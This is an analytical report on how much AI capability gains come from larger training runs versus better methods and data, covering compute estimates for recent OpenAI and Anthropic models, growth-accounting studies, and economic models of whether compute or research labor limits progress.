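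If the estimates are right, a larger final run does not guarantee a better model. But the episode doesn't show that compute had become less important. Epoch AI believes that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was rising quickly. If a lack of compute for experiments kept OpenAI from doing a larger final run, experiments and large runs do not simply compete for compute, because a company may have to do more experiments before it can make good use of a bigger run.

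Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute reaches 10 percent after four months and equals pretraining after eight. At that point, tripling post-training compute doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would use more training compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-5, and probably more than for GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good text or training tasks prevented it.

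The prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said its training run was the company's largest and the first to use more than 100,000 chips for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, but the number of chips alone doesn't show how much larger the new run was.

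Clark added that, on the tests OpenAI monitors during pretraining, Astra improved on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than Sol had improved on its own predecessor. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports results from the Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside measure that combines many tests into one score. Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and Sol scored 162. Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of Astra in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

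Astra is good evidence that OpenAI went back to larger runs, but weaker evidence that size made the difference, because it isn't possible to say how much of the gain came from size. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." According to 卜's interview summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, Brockman also said that much of the compute had gone to safety and alignment work.

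### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the improvement over those two months was about as large as earlier models had made in six. People who think the largest runs matter most can cite this jump, because Mythos also appears to be a much larger model.

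Anthropic published the index scores and the price but not the training compute. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd infers that it is about five times as large. Leaked material also described a new class of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, whose equation for software progress appeared in the section on spending, guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that the training run took around 10²⁷ FLOP.

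Price is weak evidence of a model's size, because Anthropic can also charge more when chips are scarce or customers are willing to pay. Even if the model has five times the parameters, by the rule of thumb from the first section its training run would take 5 times the compute if Anthropic used the same amount of text, and 25 times if it increased the text in proportion.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Mythos could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of the models.

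The jump may be smaller than it looks. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's index, Mythos was roughly on trend. Todd considers several explanations for a real jump, including AI speeding up Anthropic's researchers. He finds the most plausible to be chance, perhaps with some catching up after Anthropic had lagged on the index, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase would have produced gains sooner than they would otherwise have come, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate.

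A comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 somewhat supports the second explanation. Anthropic announced that model nine days after Mythos, and its score matched the older, slower trend. If Opus 4.7 was a smaller model built with the same methods, size would be the obvious reason for the difference. But Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details. Its researchers may have found methods that help only larger models, or found methods too late to use in Opus 4.7.

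### Large runs and experiments as complements

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. The formula for effective compute treats better methods and larger runs as complements because it multiplies them, so a method that halves the compute needed saves more in a big run than in a small one. Defenders of large runs can make the stronger claim that a large pretrained model, often called a base model, makes later training and experiments more productive.

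In reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds at a task has no successes to learn from. Suppose a small base model solves a hard problem in 0.1 percent of its attempts and a large one in 2 percent. In 64 attempts, the small model has a 6 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the large model a 73 percent chance. But if the large model has ten times as many parameters, each of its attempts takes about ten times as much compute. With the same compute, the small model could make 640 attempts, which would raise its chance to 47 percent. The large model is still the better choice here, but only because its success rate is 20 times as high while each attempt takes about ten times as much compute. If its success rate were 1 percent, the two models would be about equal.

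A large model can also produce training data for smaller ones. Epoch AI considers this plausible and asks whether the large model's training compute should then count toward the small one's. If a company trains a very large model, keeps it in-house and uses its output to train a smaller one for release, the large run appears in the accounts as experiment compute. The released model could then make size seem almost irrelevant, even though its developers relied on a very large run.

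Large runs may also help with research. According to Franzen, Clark told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which earlier models had played a major role in supervising the training. But Clark didn't say whether those earlier models needed to be that large to do this.

A company could test whether model size and post-training are complements by applying both an older and a newer kind of post-training to two base models of different sizes. The success rates below are invented.

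| | Older post-training | Newer post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller base model | 20% | 35% |
| Larger base model | 30% | 60% |

Here the newer training adds 15 points to the smaller model and 30 to the larger one, so newer training and larger size are complements. If they contributed independently, the newer training would add 15 points to both models, and the larger one would reach 45 percent. If size alone drove progress, the newer training would add nothing to either.

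The GPT models provide only part of such a table. GPT-4.5 was a larger base model with older post-training, and GPT-5 was probably a smaller one with newer post-training. GPT-5 did better on many tasks, so size alone can't explain the progress on those tasks. Other models support this. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. If their compute had followed the trend for the largest runs, about fivefold growth a year, it would have grown more than 50-fold over that period. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained with more than three times GPT-4's compute, didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

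None of this evidence shows whether a larger base model and newer post-training are complements or contribute independently, because testing that requires applying the newer post-training to the larger model. GPT-6 Astra comes closest, but OpenAI had a year to improve its other methods between GPT-5 and Astra. OpenAI could make a fairer comparison by applying the post-training it developed for GPT-5 to GPT-4.5's base model. The pretraining is already done, so OpenAI would only need to run the post-training and the experiments to make it work at that size. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI couldn't afford these in 2025.

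## How measured progress divides between larger runs and better methods

OpenAI changed both the size of its runs and its methods between GPT-5 and Astra, so comparing those two models can't separate the two causes. With data on many models, researchers can try growth accounting, a method from economics. Economists measure how much labor and capital an economy added, estimate the growth those inputs should have brought, and attribute the rest to technology. For AI, researchers measure training compute and attribute the progress it doesn't explain to better methods.

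### Fitting capability to compute and date

The calculation requires each model's capability, training compute and release date. Capability is hard to track over several years because models soon reach the top score on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 tests into a single scale for 179 models, so even models with no test in common can be compared. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

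They then assume this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of a larger run and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Find k from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same methods and text. Three of Meta's Llama families gave an average of 0.168.
2. Subtract k × ln(training compute) from each model's capability, which leaves b.
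3. Measure how fast b rises among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert that rise into compute: e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

So the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

By the same numbers, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have brought roughly 0.30 of that, or 54 percent. Larger runs must account for the other 0.25, which would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. That agrees with the trend of four- to fivefold growth a year for the largest runs.

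The weak point of the calculation is the slope, k. For the same frontier models and scores, the compute requirement falls fourfold a year with the slope from the Llama 2 family and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1. With a lower slope, the calculation attributes less of the improvement to larger runs and more to methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it, and their full range is 1 to 50.

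Because b is a remainder, it also includes gains that few people would attribute to training methods. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. At the average slope, OpenAI would have needed 28 times as much training compute to get that gain from size alone, and it probably used less than before. The formula therefore counts the whole gain in b. But the GPT-5 score comes from a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers, so some of the gain came from extra compute during the test.

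### Why estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold

An earlier 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put the rate at about threefold a year. It measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so it mostly missed the reasoning training that became important after 2024. The sixfold estimate uses test scores, which do reflect that training.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, gives a much higher figure. For each of several capability levels, Scher selected the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold per year, and a weighted average of the lines implied 60-fold.

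Scher's figures instead measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. Followers can save compute by distilling the leading model, an option the leader lacks. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

The measured gain also depends on how efficient the first model was. Suppose the first model to reach some level used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although a well-designed run would have needed only 10²⁶. If another company reaches that level a year later with 10²⁵, the measured gain is 40-fold, but the best available methods improved only tenfold. Estimates that start from xAI's Grok 3 are open to this objection because it used far more compute than other models with similar scores. Trend lines fitted to so few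 models can also be badly wrong, and Epoch AI mentions one that implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Share of frontier progress due to methods, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 42% |
| Test scores, most capable models | 6× | 54% |
| Test scores, models with the best methods | 9× | 59% |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10× | 60% |
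| Catching up with an existing level | 16–60× | Does not apply |

The last column shows the share of progress that comes from methods, calculated as the logarithm of the gain from methods divided by the logarithm of the total gain in effective compute. This share varies much less than the rates do. Epoch AI's 80 percent range around its best guess is 2 to 50, and even across that range the share stays between 32 and 72 percent. By the same calculation, the share was only 20 percent in Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing so fast.

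All these shares could be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI describes a statistical fit by one of its researchers that assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower. Companies also tend to improve their methods and enlarge their runs at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues avoided some of this problem by using model families with fixed methods, but their estimate depends on three sets of Llama models.

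### Looking for the gains in the methods themselves

If methods became ten times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether known improvements add up to the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They took small modern transformers and reversed the main changes from that period, including those to the activation function (a simple function inside each layer), the encoding of word positions, the normalization, the learning rate schedule and the optimizer. Together these changes explained less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, the researchers estimated that the changes they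 hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of ten. That leaves at least a 220-fold gain unexplained.

The researchers then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Over that range, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6.

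Another large gain came from Chinchilla rebalancing. An earlier rule had led companies to train models that were too large on too little text. The waste grew with the size of the run, so correcting the balance helped more in larger runs. Most of the other changes gave roughly the same small gain at every size.

By extrapolating these two changes to runs of about 10²³ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, or about 2.23-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 88 percent of the 22,000-fold gain. The changes that didn't depend on size could account for at most 46 percent.

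None of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10¹⁷, so extending the results to 10²³ FLOP is a very long extrapolation. A straight line through the two measurements above gives a 14,000-fold advantage, approximately, at that scale, while Epoch AI reads the published curve as giving more than 20,000-fold. The advantage could also stop growing before then. The study also leaves out improvements in training text and post-training. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute. That improvement is hard to explain by methods whose benefits depend on size.

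It still seems safe to draw the weaker conclusion that anyone who measured a decade of better methods only in small models would have found much slower progress than a company training large models would have.

### Gains that need both a method and a large run

When a method helps mainly in large runs, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the method and the larger run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model's parameters for each token, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives the resulting effective compute as a multiple of the small run without the method.

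| | Run of 10²⁰ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 1 | 100,000 |
| With the method | 1.1 | 400,000 |

A company that adopts the method first and enlarges its runs later gains a factor of 1.1 from the method and about 364,000 from size. A company that enlarges its runs first gains a factor of 100,000 from size and 4 from the method. Both end up with the same model. The extra factor of 3.6 appears only when a company has both the method and the larger runs, and growth accounting assigns it to one or the other by convention.

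The estimates above mostly assign it to methods. They compare old and new methods at today's sizes, so a method that researchers found years ago is credited with more progress as runs grow, even if nobody discovers anything new. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k may change as methods improve, but they didn't have enough data to test this and assumed k is fixed.

Davidson thinks companies' own measurements are less distorted, because he guesses they compare their methods every few months. Suppose a company adopts mixture of experts when its runs use 10²⁰ FLOP, and records a gain of 1.1 that quarter. In later comparisons both the old and the new methods include it, so the growing benefit of mixture of experts no longer counts as progress in methods. Companies haven't published such a series of measurements, and Davidson asks them to.

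The transformer also shows why the convention matters. Small experiments produced the idea, but much of its measured value came only when companies trained models with millions of times as much compute. A company that had stopped enlarging its runs in 2017 would have seen very little of that gain.

### Better text and better models

Much of the progress that growth accounting credits to methods may come from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effects of the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

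Over the six years, newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent. Adding a fixed benefit for each year's text to a fixed benefit for each year's recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

Together the two gains come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below sixfold a year. The experiments left out post-training and companies' private methods, and they used small models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the effect of model size, models this small should show a slow rate.

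Patel and Han think work on model design contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, because it prevented training collapses and memory shortages. They warn against concluding that it mattered little. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't capture this contribution, because the old recipe still works at that size. Asking how much compute the old recipe would need at 10²⁶ FLOP may not make sense if it would break down before reaching that scale.

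They also suspect that better text matters less in large models. A small model can learn only so much, so it benefits from strictly filtered text. A large model can learn from messier text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the model has to train on it dozens of times, which worsens results. If both suspicions are right, the 12 would shrink and the 3.7 would grow in a frontier run. No one has published the same experiment at anything near that size.

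### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Companies have better data on this than outsiders, and Anthropic released some in December 2026. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

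The figure covers complete training, including reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN reports. The figure leaves out the experiments behind the releases, the models Anthropic kept in-house, and any exceptions among the largest models.

The table gives a rough calculation of how much the exceptions matter. It compares GPT-4, from March 2023, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 2026 Claude model at the 10²⁶ limit and with Claude Mythos Preview, using Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for the latter. It assumes three years of progress in methods at each rate.

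| Model | Growth in compute since GPT-4 | Share due to methods at 3× a year | Share due to methods at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude model at 10²⁶ FLOP | 5× | 67% | 77% |
| Mythos at a guessed 10²⁷ FLOP | 50× | 46% | 58% |

Better methods account for most of the progress in models under the limit, even at the slower rate. For Mythos, the split is close to even if the guess is right. Kaplan's statement therefore seems well supported for most Claude models but uncertain for Mythos, the model people cite most often as a success for larger runs.

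Outsiders' overestimates of compute also affect measured rates of efficiency gain. Suppose analysts had the right compute figure for a 2024 model but put a 2026 model's compute three times too high. They would understate the efficiency gain over those two years by a factor of three, so a measured gain of sixfold a year would really be about tenfold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and he has now halved his estimate of the number of chips involved.

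自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not break the gains down by method. "Algorithmic progress" could therefore include new model designs, better training text, reinforcement learning or training on a larger model's output. In the last case, the smaller model's measured efficiency would leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from a larger Mythos model.

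Reinforcement learning is a similar case. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although o3 had the worse pretraining loss. The two companies measure loss on different texts and ran the tests with different settings, but each comparison here is between one company's models, so the difference in texts matters less. Pretraining can't explain the gains. Better methods and the extra compute used for reinforcement learning each explain part of them.

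Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is compatible with a modest final run, because a company can use compute to find better methods and then train a model that needs less of it. He didn't say how much of Anthropic's compute went to finding better methods, so the disclosure is better evidence that most progress comes from methods than that additional compute should go to experiments.

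### When the gains arrive all at once

Growth accounting also assumes that a year's progress comes from that year's work. OpenAI's recent results fit this assumption poorly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining results since GPT-3.5 as perplexity, another way of expressing loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

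*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for this that doesn't require a sudden acceleration in research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, and Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI could then have trained a few larger models in quick succession, using chips it had accumulated in the meantime. Measuring progress by calendar year would credit 2026 with discoveries from 2024 and 2025, and an analyst would still have to separate the effect of those discoveries from that of the larger runs.

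This explanation is a guess, as gw says, but it fits the timing. Improvement on capability tests did not speed up as much as improvement in the loss, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why.

### Two companies with the same chips

Suppose two companies can each do 100 units of training in a given period. Company A puts all of it into one run with today's methods. Company B spends 90 units on experiments and trains with the remaining 10. At first, Company A has ten times as much effective compute. Company B catches up when its methods are ten times as efficient:

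years to catch up = ln(10) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in methods)

At sixfold a year this takes about 15 months, and at threefold it takes about 25 months. After that, Company B's lead grows for as long as its methods keep improving and Company A's don't.

Fifteen months is a long time to be behind in this industry, and the actual lag may be longer. If the new methods work best in large runs, Company B loses part of their benefit by training at a tenth of the size. Suppose their advantage shrinks by a factor of 2.6 when the run is ten times smaller, as the transformer's did in small experiments. To be ten times as efficient in Company B's run, the methods must then be 26 times as efficient at full size, which takes about 22 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

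A bigger problem is the assumption that Company B's own experiments produced the gain. The sixfold rate describes the best models from the whole industry, and it results from many companies' experiments, published research and growing numbers of chips. One company with constant capacity would probably improve more slowly. Some of the gain also comes from researchers' work rather than compute, as in the model that Tadepalli uses.

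Suppose methods improve threefold a year through publications, hired staff and other sources open to both companies, and Company B's experiments only double that yearly improvement. Company A has to train again to use the public improvements, but it needs few experiments to find them. Company B gains on Company A by a factor of two a year and catches up in 40 months. If the experiments add nothing that Company A can't get elsewhere, Company B never catches up.

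Company A could also learn Company B's private methods after a delay. If Company A can make them work at full size, it again has ten times as much effective compute as Company B. The value of Company B's experiments therefore depends on how long it can keep the results private, and no estimate of yearly progress measures that.

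## Whether compute or researchers limit the pace of discovery

How much a company gains from additional experiment compute depends on how much research labor it has, and AI systems are now adding to that labor quickly.

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. Whitfill and Wu use this one for AI research:

rate of improvement in methods = θ × A^φ × F^λ

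A is the efficiency of the company's methods, θ is a constant, and F is research effort, which labor and experiment compute produce together. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain as methods improve. The exponent λ is at most 1 and represents the loss from doing more work in parallel.

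### How far one input can replace the other

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can make up for missing compute, or compute for missing researchers. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. Economists call the case of exactly 1 Cobb-Douglas, and its formula is simple:

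F = compute^γ × labor^(1 − γ)

For all other values of σ, the formula is:

F = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when a company adds labor but no compute. Labor and compute start out equally important (γ = 0.5).

| Labor multiplied by | Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Complements (σ = 0.71) | Perfect complements (σ = 0) |
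|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 5.7 | 1 |

Unless labor and compute are perfect complements, ten times the labor brings fairly similar gains whatever the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, but with a hundred times the labor, the gains differ ninefold depending on σ. A company's experience with ordinary hiring is therefore a poor guide to what a huge number of AI researchers could do.

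### More researchers or faster researchers

Adding researchers also causes losses unrelated to compute. Teams unknowingly try the same ideas, and everyone spends more time keeping track of what others are doing. Suppose a hundred times as many researchers are only as useful as the original staff working ten times as fast. If progress grows as labor^0.55 with compute fixed, it speeds up by a factor of 3.5 (10^0.55) rather than 12.6 (100^0.55).

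These losses may have been large in the past. A commenter on Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) guessed that the labor in frontier AI research had grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold in 13 years, but that the useful increase was more like 100-fold after allowing for overlap and differences in quality.

AI can provide both more workers and faster ones, so analysts often express its help as an increase in speed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that AI provides a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if a company would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour. The speedup has to cover everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

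### Opposite estimates from the same data

To estimate σ at real companies, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that every company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case, σ determines how companies respond to prices:

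ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages and companies respond by using six times as much per employee, σ is about 2.58. If they use only 1.6 times as much, σ is about 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. But as frontier models get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, those that are a substantial fraction of the size of the largest run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

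The estimates differ because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose a hypothetical company keeps the same number of researchers for several years, while wages double and the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth. Its largest training run and its research compute both grow 1,000-fold.

- Raw compute has become 20 times cheaper relative to wages, and the company uses 1,000 times as much per researcher. That gives σ = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20), or 2.3.
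- A near-frontier experiment takes 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it has become 50 times more expensive relative to wages. The company still runs just as many per researcher, which gives σ = 0.

In both cases the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If compute is the input, the company is buying more of it as it gets cheaper, and seems to be replacing labor with it. If the input is near-frontier experiments, the company seems unable to do without them, since it keeps paying for them even though they have become much more expensive.

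Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they applied OpenAI's reported 1:3 ratio of research to training compute to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but stable, only the constant in their equation would change, but a ratio that shifted over time would distort the estimate. In the version with near-frontier experiments, using a constant ratio means assuming that each company could always run the same number of them, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

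The table shows how such a change would affect the estimates for the invented company.

| True ratio of research to training compute | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Rose ninefold | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Stayed the same | 2.3 | 0 |
| Fell to a ninth | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Fell to a fiftieth | 1 | 1 |

A ninefold change shifts both estimates substantially, but one still indicates substitutes and the other complements. They agree only after a 50-fold fall. The constant ratio therefore makes both estimates unreliable but doesn't explain why they conflict.

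Other data are rough too. The staff numbers include people who work on products, and where a company released no major model in a year, Whitfill and Wu reused the previous year's training compute. When they allow for such errors, the approximate 95 percent ranges are 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. The second range includes values at which compute and researchers are fairly mild complements.

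Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. They have better data for raw compute, but if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously. This favors near-frontier experiments as the input, but less strongly than it seems to, because research compute in these data is always a third of training compute. The added variable therefore puts the same figures on both sides of the equation.

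### The argument that compute will be the bottleneck

The value of σ matters most for forecasts of what happens when AI does the research. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without any additional hardware. The compute-bottleneck argument against this has four premises:

1. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which methods work.
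2. Beyond some point, more or better thinking can't replace experiments.
3. AI can multiply research labor much faster than companies can add chips.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

If all four are true, AI labor speeds up progress until experiments run short, and after that progress slows down again.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, better methods allow a company to run more AI researchers on the same chips. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when φ + λ is above 1. If σ equals 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), φ + (1 − γ) × λ must be above 1, and if σ is below 1, φ itself must be above 1. With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the three values are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5, so progress keeps accelerating only if σ is above 1, meaning that labor and compute are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, since progress would then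 accelerate even with a constant human staff.

Davidson discusses a version of the argument by Epoch AI, which cited an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, even unlimited labor would make progress only about six times as fast. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, as his figures show:

| σ | Fastest possible progress with today's compute |
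|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Most of his replies address the second premise. He argues that researchers with plenty of time could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early, and make every part of the software faster. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so he expects manufacturing data to overstate the bottleneck. Those data also come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude.

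He also points out that manufacturing studies count workers and ignore how clever they are. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best. The median answer was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence for such a large effect. If they are right, better researchers would be enough to reach the ceiling for σ = 0.71, even if the company didn't add any more of them.

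Smaller experiments help with some questions much more than with others. Learning rates and similar settings carry over from tiny models, but the best public evidence on long reinforcement learning runs comes from tests at a sixth of full size. If AI researchers made everything else fast, the questions that need large experiments would take up more and more of the remaining time. Davidson replies that a company needs only one route to better AI and will choose one where compute is less of a constraint, such as improving the software around a model or letting the model generate its own training data.

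The table of ceilings also assumes that labor and compute limit progress equally today. The commenter on Davidson's post challenged this by imagining an AI industry that has today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob. The formula with a low σ would predict that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only a few times in Bob's industry too, although real companies already work far faster than Bob could.

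The ceiling therefore also depends on how much compute companies have relative to labor at the start. With σ = 0.71, if they now have ten times as much as the balanced case assumes, the ceiling rises from about 6 to 23. If they have a tenth as much, it falls to 2.3. The commenter estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, far more than labor. If raw compute and labor were strong complements, labor should have become the scarce input long ago, and companies would have had little reason to keep buying chips for experiments. They have bought more than ever, so the bottleneck argument is stronger for near-frontier experiments than for raw compute.

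### What the last decade shows

Davidson argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so far fewer near-frontier experiments are possible now than ten years ago, yet methods have kept improving.

A defender of the argument can answer that progress at the frontier depends on what the leading companies can run, and that these companies have taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity, for example, grew roughly as fast as the largest training runs in 2024 and 2025. On this account, no leading company had to manage with fewer chips in the past decade, so the effect of a shortage on progress is untested.

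But the answer conflicts with the fourth premise. If the number of near-frontier experiments at a leading company stayed level and extra researchers couldn't replace them, then research effort was constant. If ideas were also getting harder to find, the yearly percentage improvement in methods should have fallen steadily. The available estimates, about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023 and about sixfold for recent models, show no sign of that, though they measure different things and have very wide ranges, so they could hide a slow decline. Companies may also have gotten better at learning from small experiments. That would be labor replacing compute, which the bottleneck argument allows within limits.

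### A slow company with the same compute

Ryan Greenblatt and co-authors proposed a thought experiment about a slow corporation that has the same total compute as a normal company but much less time and fewer researchers. People who believe compute alone limits progress should expect the slow corporation to do just as well. The table uses simplified numbers and adds a company with fast AI researchers for comparison.

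| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 50 weeks | 2,500 weeks |
| Chips | 50 million | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Total chip-weeks | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Researcher-weeks | 200 | 50,000 | 125 million |

The automated company's project takes 50 calendar weeks and uses a million chips, the same as the normal company's. The automated company's researchers think 50 times as fast as humans, so the project feels to them like 2,500 weeks.

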